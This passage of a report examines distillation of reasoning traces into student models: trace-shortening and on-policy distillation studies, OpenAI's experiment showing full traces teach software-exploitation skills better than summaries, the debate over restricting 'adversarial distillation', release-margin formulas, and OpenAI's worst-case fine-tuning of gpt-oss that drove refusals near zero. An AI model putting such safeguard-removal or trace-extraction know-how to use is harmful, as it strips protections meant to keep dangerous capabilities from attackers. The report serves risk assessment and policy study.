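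Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 462,000 of R1's mathematics traces, on 512,000 of its science and technology traces, or on both. The mathematics traces teach long reasoning but contain little science.

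They also had R1 extract general facts from its own traces on the test questions, leaving out anything specific to a question or its answer. They put these facts in the prompt. The table gives scores on GPQA, the larger test that includes GPQA Diamond.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| Trained on mathematics traces | 39.5 | 36.2 |
| Trained on science traces | 41.6 | 39.0 |
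| Trained on both | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Starting model, given R1's facts | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| Trained on both, given R1's facts | 54.5 | 54.7 |

Giving the starting models the right facts in the prompt helped them more than training on hundreds of thousands of traces did. The benefits largely added up, as the trace-trained students improved by another 14 or 15 points when they had the facts. When the starting models instead received facts extracted from their own reasoning, their scores barely changed, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the gain.

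The comparison probably overstates the role of knowledge, because R1 selected the facts while solving the problem, and selecting relevant facts is part of reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues checked the facts from 300 traces by hand and found no leaked answers, but they acknowledge that a well-chosen fact can narrow the search even if the model had already learned it.

A further experiment shows why training on mathematics traces also helps with science. The group extracted facts from the mathematics-trained students' reasoning and quizzed the starting models on them. On the facts from GPQA questions, the starting Qwen model got 72.3% right and its mathematics-trained version 73.0%, so the training had added almost no knowledge. Yet the starting model scored 63.7% on the group's selection from MMLU-Pro when given facts from the student's reasoning in its prompt, compared with 59.0% when given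 facts from its own reasoning. The mathematics-trained student had become better at recalling relevant facts that both models knew.

When the group raised the thinking budgets of leading commercial models, scores also rose more on science questions that involve mathematics than on other science questions. This fits the results for DeepSeek's student models, whose gains were several times larger on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. For a skill that depends on specialist facts, traces from another subject may help a model use what it knows, but any missing facts would have to be added to the training data or the prompt.

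### Cutting the traces in half

Much of the extra compute comes from the length of the traces, so several groups have tried shortening them. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) first tested which part of a training example a student model learns from. They trained Qwen3 base models on both the tokens in published traces and the probabilities a larger Qwen3 model assigned to those tokens. The students took the whole example as input, but the group calculated the loss on only some of it: the question, the trace, the final answer or a combination of these.

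Training on the answer alone gave the lowest AIME scores, while training on the trace alone did about as well as training on everything. Because the number of examples and the text given to the student stayed the same, this is better evidence than the equal-size comparison that most of the benefit comes from the trace itself. However, training on the trace still covers many more tokens than training on the answer.

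The group then trained on only the first half of each example. Across five datasets and three teacher-student pairs, this kept an average of 91% of the AIME accuracy that full examples gave, with about half the training time and compute. In one set-up, peak memory fell from 68 to 37 gigabytes, low enough for a smaller and cheaper chip. Training on the second half gave much worse results. In a sample of traces, the teacher usually first reached the correct answer near the middle of the text, and much of the rest was checking and restating.

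The 91% is a share of the final score, which includes what the student scored before training, so it makes the method look slightly better than it is. If full traces raised a hypothetical student's score from 10% to 20%, 91% of the final score would be 18.2%, which keeps 82% of the gain. Results varied widely, from 75% to 99% of the score with full traces. Chen and colleagues used only examples shorter than about 4,000 tokens, well below the average for DeepSeek's mathematics traces, so the finding may not apply to the long traces that produced the largest gains. Students with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing, no matter how much of the trace they were trained on.

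### Rewriting traces in fewer words

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had other models summarise the traces instead. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and gpt-oss-120B, each wrote about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B then condensed them to 9–21% of their original length. These are average scores after full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's traces.

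| Student | Full traces | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Full traces gave the best average in every case, but the rewritten traces averaged only three to six points lower. Across both teachers, using rewritten traces made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Those savings don't account for the rewriting itself.

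Griot and colleagues also removed the traces and trained on the final answers alone. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the 9B student scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% when trained on full traces. Full fine-tuning on answers alone was unstable, and the 9B student kept writing until it hit the length limit on almost every question.

As another control, the group truncated full traces to the length of Ministral's rewritten ones. The smaller students usually did worse when trained on the truncated traces than on the rewritten ones, so a good summary can preserve more of a trace's useful content than its opening does. The larger students did about as well with either, but wrote longer answers after training on the truncated traces.

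Rewriting the traces lowered the three larger students' scores most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points, perhaps because a summary drops drug names and doses that the student could have learned. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher after training on rewritten traces than on full ones. After training on full traces, it often ran out of its 8,192 tokens before answering.

The mathematics tests here were mostly school-level word problems. The OpenThoughts team found that cutting traces to about 300 tokens left a student model worse at AIME than it was before training. Short traces are probably enough for problems with a direct solution, but they leave out the attempts and corrections that hard problems need.

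### On-policy distillation

Both kinds of shortening follow the usual method of training the student on text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, which Alibaba used for its smaller Qwen3 models, the student generates its own attempt and the teacher scores every token. This reduces exposure bias because the student is trained to continue from its own mistakes.

For a question q and an attempt y₁, y₂, … written by the student, the loss is

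L = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | q, y₁, … , yₜ₋₁) − log r(yₜ | q, y₁, … , yₜ₋₁)]

where p is the student's probability for the token and r is the teacher's. The average over the student's attempts is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the student favours tokens that the teacher would rarely write.

Suppose the student works out 17 × 6 as "60 + 40 = 100", with these invented probabilities:

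| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| + | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Nearly the whole penalty falls on "40", where the mistake happened. The final 100 is wrong, but it follows from 60 + 40, so the teacher would have written it too. Ordinary RL would give the whole attempt one score, and the student would need many attempts to learn which step caused the failure.

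Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, measures the compute savings. The company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. It then compared the compute needed for two ways of reaching 70%, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Student's compute | Teacher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
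| First 400,000 traces | 60% | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Then 1.6 million more traces | about 70% (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| Or on-policy distillation | 70% | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On-policy distillation took about 150 training steps to go from 60% to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training on 1.6 million more traces would take 9 times as much compute if those traces already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still has to generate them. When the first stage, which both methods need, is included, the ratios fall to 3.4 and 4.4. The company did not run the training on the extra traces, but estimated its result from the trend up to 400,000 traces.

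The Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes, come from completed runs. Starting from a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. The gap was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, where RL scored 61.3% and distillation scored 63.3%.

Thinking Machines Lab based its compute estimates on Qwen3-32B as the teacher but ran the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's own reasoning version of the student's base model. The experiment therefore shows how little compute it takes to recreate an ability that the developer has already trained into a related model, not that a much stronger, unrelated teacher would work as well.

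In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL and then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute. Even a student trained on a single mathematics question, which it attempted 5,120 times, came close to its teacher on AIME. RL uses most of its compute to find a good way to solve problems, which a student can then copy with much less.

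On-policy distillation can also repair some of the forgetting that fine-tuning causes. After Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

By April 2026, the developers of the Chinese models MiMo and GLM-5 had also adopted on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Like classic distillation, it needs the teacher's probabilities, so outsiders still have to train on traces when a closed model returns only text.

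## OpenAI's test of full traces on cyber skills

A closed model usually returns an answer and a summary of its reasoning rather than the full trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes an experiment on how much more a student learns from full traces than from summaries. The experiment measured the ability to attack software, a skill that can do direct harm, while the earlier cases mostly measured success on school exams and contest problems.

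### One starting model, two training sets

The teacher was a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber capability "Critical". Kovacs (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that a model reaches that level when it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities by itself across many well-defended systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

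*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the Japanese news report that gives the scores in most detail, also describes the test's design. The teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then used SFT to train two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that ordinary users see and the other on the full traces. Both students then had a light round of RL that rewarded correct answers.

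OpenAI tested both students' cyber skills on ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in browsers and similar software. Japan's AI Safety Institute also uses it. OpenAI varied how many tokens the students could use, up to about 520,000 output-weighted tokens.

The teacher's tasks were defensive, but ExploitBench tests offensive skills. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same reasoning as finding one to exploit. OpenAI concludes that enough full traces of permitted work can teach skills that go beyond that work. If so, a company can't prevent its traces from teaching offensive skills just by having the model refuse to carry out attacks.

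### Scores before and after RL

| Stage | Token budget | ExploitBench, summaries | ExploitBench, full traces | SEC-bench Pro, summaries | SEC-bench Pro, full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | largest | 13.9 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After RL | largest (about 520,000) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After RL | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 | – | – |

At the largest budget, the full-trace student led on both tests, before and after RL. RL widened its lead on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 points and narrowed its lead on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8 points.

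RL made more difference than the choice between summaries and full traces. It added 12.3 points to the summary student's score on ExploitBench and 29.1 on SEC-bench Pro. After RL, the summary student scored well above where the full-trace student had been before RL. Someone who has only summaries, but can run RL on security tasks that a program can check, might therefore do better than someone with full traces who stops at SFT.

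The summary student's rise from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro is large for a light round of RL. Like many of the mathematics results, it suggests that the student already had much of the ability it needed but seldom used it successfully.

With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the full-trace student scored 13.6%. Raising the budget to the maximum added 8.2 points to the summary student's score and 22.4 to the full-trace student's. The most likely reason is that a model trained on long traces needs more tokens to finish its reasoning. The large-budget scores are more relevant for judging the danger from a determined attacker, because an attacker with a valuable target can use half a million tokens. The small-budget scores matter more for low-budget attacks on many targets at once.

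Even the better student scored far below the best models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If the teacher in this experiment also scored 100%, the full-trace student closed at most 36% of the gap between the starting model and the teacher, and less if the starting model scored above zero. By comparison, s1 closed 70% of its gap on AIME 2024.

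### The missing starting score

日本時事新聞's account doesn't identify the student model. It also omits the model's score before training, so readers can't calculate how much either student gained. The 9.8 points are the advantage of full traces over summaries, whereas the gains reported for s1, LIMO and OpenThoughts are improvements over the starting model. The total gain from training on full traces could be much larger than 9.8 points.

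Training on the summaries may also have done some harm, since two groups found that training on short worked solutions lowered a model's mathematics scores. If so, part of the full-trace student's lead came from avoiding that harm. The choice of student model also matters, since Qwen and Llama models of similar size gained very different amounts from the same 17,000 traces.

Full traces are longer than summaries, so the student trained on them presumably also received more text. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the traces' content from the effect of their length. This hardly affects OpenAI's practical question, because anyone who obtains full traces also gets the extra text.

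OpenAI used only one student model, and says it will continue testing with other student models and training procedures. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they would need Astra's full traces, which OpenAI withholds. A university group could try the same design with an open-weight teacher by having a model summarise the teacher's traces.

OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion. It sells access to the models whose reasoning it hides, and has named competition as one reason for hiding it. The experiment gives it a safety reason as well, and OpenAI chose the student, the training and the tests. Still, it published the small-budget result, which weakens its case. The main finding is also consistent with the OpenThoughts team's results. That team had no such interest, and saw a large loss when it shortened its traces. Full traces probably teach cyber skills better than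 summaries, but the estimate of how much better comes from one company's test of one student.

### Which teachers outsiders can use

Closed laboratories hide full traces and also restrict what customers may do with the output they receive. OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on the day it published the experiment. According to 日本時事新聞, customers who want to build a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use those models or their output to create training data or tasks, to grade or rank answers, or to select data. The ban also covers people who do this work for someone else and train nothing themselves. Companies that resell direct access to the models need OpenAI's approval first.

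These rules cover much more than copying traces. The Sky-T1 and OpenThoughts teams used GPT-4o-mini to prepare training data without copying OpenAI's reasoning, but this could still break the new policies if OpenAI regarded the resulting models as substitutes for its own.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that outsiders had extracted hidden reasoning from closed models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but without hard evidence.

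OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their defences. In OpenAI's own tests, one type of extraction attempt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For another type, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two sets of results. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the defences Anthropic announced in October reduced suspected extraction by up to 99%.

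None of this applies to open-weight reasoning models such as R1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, whose full traces anyone can still collect. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several newer open-weight releases, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code.

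Hiding a closed model's traces therefore protects a skill only while that model is better at it than the best open-weight models. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that a student could still learn a good deal from its traces, but OpenAI's experiment did not include a student trained on an open-weight model's traces for comparison.

In July 2026, OpenAI signed a letter from Nvidia, also backed by Meta and Microsoft, that warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. But OpenAI's experiment raises a question about releasing such models, because if full traces of defensive work can teach attack skills, anyone with an open reasoning model that has strong cyber skills can generate as many of those traces as they want.

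### The case for restriction

The laboratories and their supporters call unauthorised distillation "adversarial", but they don't all define the term the same way. OpenAI uses it for any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's output or reasoning to train or improve another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, limits it to distillation that benefits a foreign adversary. Distillation by an American start-up in breach of OpenAI's terms would therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

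The main safety argument is that a student can acquire a teacher's skills without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the leading laboratories' industry body, warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training. DeepSeek's students, which were much less safe than R1, support this. But anyone who has a model's weights can weaken its refusals by fine-tuning, so the added skill matters more to an attacker than the missing refusals. OpenAI's experiment on cyber skills is therefore better evidence for restriction than the safety tests are.

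CNAS adds a national-security argument. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of computing power, and training on American models' output lets them use less of it. Once one company publishes the resulting model, others can distil from it freely. The White House's science office made a similar accusation in April 2026, describing "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. OpenAI supports legislation of this kind and tighter controls on chip exports.

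CNAS's evidence is mostly about the scale of the activity. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that this came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS puts R1's entire fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens and writes that each company's share would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to several.

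The number of tokens also doesn't measure how much the students improved. CNAS acknowledges that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American output, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers a benefit mainly from the companies' continued effort, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if there were no benefit. It also calls for smaller controlled experiments. OpenAI's test is one, but it compares students trained on two kinds of American output and includes no student trained without American output.

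### The case against restriction

The most immediate harm is to paying users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. A trace doesn't always describe what an agent is doing accurately, but it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. A user who notices it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes a database, for example.

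This is a serious objection, because the company that hides the trace is usually not the one that suffers if the agent fails. OpenAI can monitor the full reasoning, but it knows less than the customer about what the agent is supposed to do. Summaries preserve some of the warning, but OpenAI's experiment tested only how well they train a student, not how much of the warning they preserve.

The defences also create work for developers who have no interest in distillation. With OpenAI's newer models, a program that changes an earlier part of a conversation, for instance by shortening old results to save space, loses the hidden reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make its answers worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without changing what is already there, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations.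 Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's document doesn't include the number of legitimate requests it blocks.

Restricting access to traces also limits research. The s1 team could train on Gemini's traces only because Google's API returned them at the time. The Frontier Model Forum warns against impeding legitimate research, and concedes that every method it lists as adversarial also has harmless uses, which makes abuse hard to detect. Researchers can still do some of this work with open-weight teachers. The Allen Institute used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3, which CNAS cites as a legitimate case, and most experiments on how students learn from traces can use such teachers too. But experiments with open-weight teachers can't show what the strongest closed models' traces would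 add to a released model, which a developer would want to know when deciding how large a release margin to leave.

Some critics want more distillation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said of the Chinese companies' activity, "I would do nothing", and suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Permission to distil would remove the disadvantage that American open-weight developers face when they obey the closed laboratories' terms and their rivals ignore them. It would also put more of the closed models' skills into weights that anyone can download. The laboratories could share mathematics traces and withhold those about security, but they would find it hard to decide which traces were safe to share, because OpenAI's student models learned to attack software from traces of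 programming and defensive work.

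## What the cases imply for release margins

The table compares the main cases on AIME 2024, a test that nearly all of the projects used.

| Student | Starting model | Released | Months later | Teacher | Traces | Before | After | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sept 2024 | 4 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Sept 2024 | 4 | R1 | 600,000 (of 800,000 examples) | 26.7 | 72.6 | 86% |
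| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sept 2024 | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 70% |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sept 2024 | 5 | R1 | 1,000 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 56% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sept 2024 | 5 | R1 and others | 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Sept 2024 | 9 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 15.0 | 69.0 | 86% |
| Nvidia Nano | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 | R1 | 3.9 million | 10.0 | 62.5 | 75% |
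| Nvidia Super | Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 3 | R1 | 3.9 million | 25.8 | 63.3 | 69% |
| Nvidia Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 9 | R1 | 3.9 million | 20.0 | 74.6 | 91% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 1 | R1-0528 | not disclosed | 76.0 | 86.0 | 65% |

Nvidia's scores were measured after SFT and before RL. DeepSeek published no score for its starting model, so its row uses the score Muennighoff and colleagues measured for the instruct version. LIMO's share is calculated as if R1 were its only teacher. The last row compares the student with Alibaba's own reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's cyber test is missing because its starting score is unknown.

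In every row, the main teacher came out after the starting model, so Alibaba and Meta couldn't have run these experiments before they released their weights.

### How much of the gap the students closed

For DeepSeek's 32B student, the shares on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond are

AIME: (72.6 − 26.7) / (79.8 − 26.7) = 86%

GPQA: (62.1 − 49.0) / (71.5 − 49.0) = 58%

The choice of baseline hardly changes the share of the gap closed, which is 88% with Alibaba's own, lower AIME score for the instruct model. The choice of teacher score matters more. The traces came from an unfinished version of R1 that scored 74.0%, and the student closed 97% of the gap to that version.

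s1 closed 70% of the gap to Gemini. When the same team switched to R1's traces, the share fell to 56%, but the student's score rose by almost seven points because R1 was so much stronger than Gemini. A high share can therefore go with a lower score.

s1's 70% also depends on very few problems. Google's API kept returning errors on test questions, so Muennighoff and colleagues entered the 30 AIME problems by hand on Gemini's web page and left out the GPQA questions. If Gemini had solved one problem more or one fewer, s1's share would have been 64% or 78%.

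DeepSeek's other students show the effect of size. These shares use Alibaba's scores for the instruct models as baselines and R1 as the teacher.

| Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 35% | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen, 7B | 66% | 45% | 36% |
| Llama, 8B | 60% | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen, 14B | 84% | 71% | 52% |
| Qwen, 32B | 88% | 78% | 57% |

Among the Qwen students, larger models closed a larger share of the gap on all three tests. Every student closed the largest share in mathematics and the smallest in science, so the share on one kind of task poorly predicts the share on another. Applying the 32B student's AIME share to GPQA Diamond would predict a score of about 69%, seven points too high.

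Pretraining matters at least as much as size. After training on LIMO's 817 examples, the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat closed at most 13% of the gap to R1, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct closed 64%. The amount of data matters too. Llama 3.1 8B reached 37.0% on AIME with 100,000 traces, 50.4% with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples and 62.5% with Nvidia's 3.9 million traces, though the three projects also used different recipes.

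The largest gains came from models that nobody had yet trained to reason at length. Qwen3-8B already scored 76.0% with reasoning on, so closing 65% of the remaining gap added only ten points. A developer that publishes an ordinary instruct model leaves outsiders much more room to improve it than one that publishes a reasoning model with the same score.

### A worked margin

Rearranging the definition of gap closed gives a rough forecast:

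later score = starting score + gap closed × (future teacher's score − starting score)

The invented developer's danger level is 60% on a test of a dangerous skill, and its model scores 45%. The table shows what a student trained from that model might score if it closed each of three shares of the gap to its teacher. The first share is the most that OpenAI's full-trace student can have closed on ExploitBench if its teacher scored 100%. The other two are the shares that DeepSeek's 32B student closed in science and mathematics.

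| Future teacher's score | 36% closed | 58% closed | 86% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| 70 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 66.5 |
| 90 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 83.7 |
| 100 | 64.8 | 76.9 | 92.3 |

The 15-point margin is more than enough for a teacher at 50%, whichever share is right, but too small for a teacher at 90% in all three columns.

The developer can also work backwards from the danger level L. If g is the gap closed and T the future teacher's score, the highest safe starting score is

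S = (L − gT) / (1 − g)

With g at 58%, the released model's starting score can be at most 46.2% if the teacher scores 70%, and at most 18.6% if the teacher scores 90%. The stronger teacher raises the required margin from 14 points to 41, even if the released model stays the same.

If g × T is greater than L, the formula gives a negative number, which would mean no model is weak enough to release. That can't be right for a model that barely writes working code. The formula assumes that training closes a fixed share of the gap, but the Qwen1.5 result suggests that weakly pretrained models close much less of it. The formula is a reasonable guide only for starting models similar to those in the cases.

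In a test on past data, assuming the wrong teacher causes a larger error than assuming the wrong share of the gap closed. Suppose Alibaba had known that a student built on Qwen2.5-32B would close 86% of the gap, but had assumed that the teacher would be QwQ-32B-Preview, the open-weight reasoning model it released in November 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, so the formula predicts 47%, which is 26 points below the 72.6% that DeepSeek's student reached two months later. If Alibaba had instead known R1's future score but expected the student to close only 56% of the gap, as s1.1 did, the formula would predict 56%, which is 16 points too low.

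A developer can also estimate the share before release by running a trial distillation with the best teacher it has. It can't test a teacher that doesn't exist yet, so the strongest closed model is probably the best stand-in. In September 2024, the month Qwen2.5 came out, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, and announced the full version of o1, which scored 74.4%. Those scores give forecasts of 64% and 68%, about nine and five points too low. The forecasts are this close because R1 caught up with o1 within months.

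Such a forecast soon goes out of date. In May 2025, R1-0528 scored 91.4%, and with that teacher the same calculation gives 82%.

Even when a teacher's score is known, it predicts the student's score only imperfectly. Guha and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a far worse teacher than R1, although the two tie on AIME 2024. The forecast also leaves out any RL after distillation, which took Nvidia's Ultra from 74.6% to 80.8%, just past R1. A cautious developer would add an allowance for RL to the forecast and test with as many tokens per answer as a well-funded attacker could afford.

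### From contest scores to dangerous skills

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a model as "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Developers' definitions of danger, like this one, don't usually specify a test score, so the developer has to judge which score on which test corresponds to the definition. The AIME results can't help much with this judgement.

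Mathematics contests suit trace distillation unusually well, because similar problems are plentiful and their answers are easy to check. An attack on a company's network takes many steps, some of which give no clear sign of success or failure. Laboratory work in biology depends on practical knowledge that may not be in the model or the teacher's traces.

A model with a low score can also pose a serious danger if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a system. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences for the attacker, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. On such a task, a rise from 1% to 5% may matter more than a rise from 50% to 90% on AIME.

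The cases therefore give good reason to expect large gains in reasoning after release, but a developer can't assume the same point gain on a test of cyber or biological skills. The developer needs to run the trial distillation and measure the gain on that test.

### Weights that are several years old

No starting model in the table was more than nine months old when its student came out. Published weights stay available for much longer, and there is little evidence about the effect of training them later. Griot and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in 2026, at least a year and a half after its release, but they used mostly school-level word problems, so their scores can't extend the AIME series.

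Teachers keep improving after a model is released, which raises the score the model could reach by training on their traces. But older models tend to have had poorer pretraining, which limits how much of the gap with the teacher they can close. Anyone choosing a starting model will also usually prefer a newer one. Llama 3.1 8B probably matters less to an attacker in late 2026 than it did in early 2025, even if today's teachers could improve it further.

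That second point holds only while other developers keep publishing better models. If they stopped, for instance because of new laws, the old weights would remain the best ones available, and people would have a reason to keep improving them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for GPU time, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

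They first used RL to reward the model for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on tests such as GPQA held up. For biology, they continued RL on a mixture of public and internal questions and let the model search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

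The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web search.

The cyber training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. On practice networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly blame general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading the output of tools and giving up too early on good ideas.

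OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights.

The team tried a stronger teacher only briefly, and only for cyber skills. An internal precursor of o3 attempted some of the training challenges, and the team fine-tuned gpt-oss on the precursor's successful runs. They also tried having gpt-oss reword those runs first, so the training text would be closer to its own writing. Neither the original nor the reworded runs improved the scores.

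This is evidence against assuming that traces always help. gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL, so it had less to gain than Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. But the trial was also narrow, with runs from fewer than 264 challenges, while Qwen2.5-7B needed far more than 17,000 traces for its largest gains. The teacher was also too weak to test the main danger. The o3 family was well below High in cybersecurity, so a student could have matched it and still passed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, arrived 13 months later.

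For biology, OpenAI had a more suitable teacher in ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025 and was already treating as High capability in that field. Wallace and colleagues describe RL for biology but no training on ChatGPT Agent's traces. Such training would have shown more directly what outsiders might do once they had an open teacher of that strength.

They list other ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools and the lack of further pretraining. OpenAI had removed about half the data in several biology-related pretraining sets, and an attacker might try to add such material back. This would probably have little effect, since o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without removing that data, did no better on the biology tests once its refusals were gone.

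The study is still a much better basis for a release decision than a test of the unmodified model. It measures what present-day fine-tuning can do, which the developer would otherwise have to guess and cover with part of the margin. The developer then has to add a margin for teacher models that don't exist yet, and the study gives no figure for that.

### Margins in the EU code and company frameworks

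The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes it as voluntary. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, so it wouldn't apply to every starting model in the cases.

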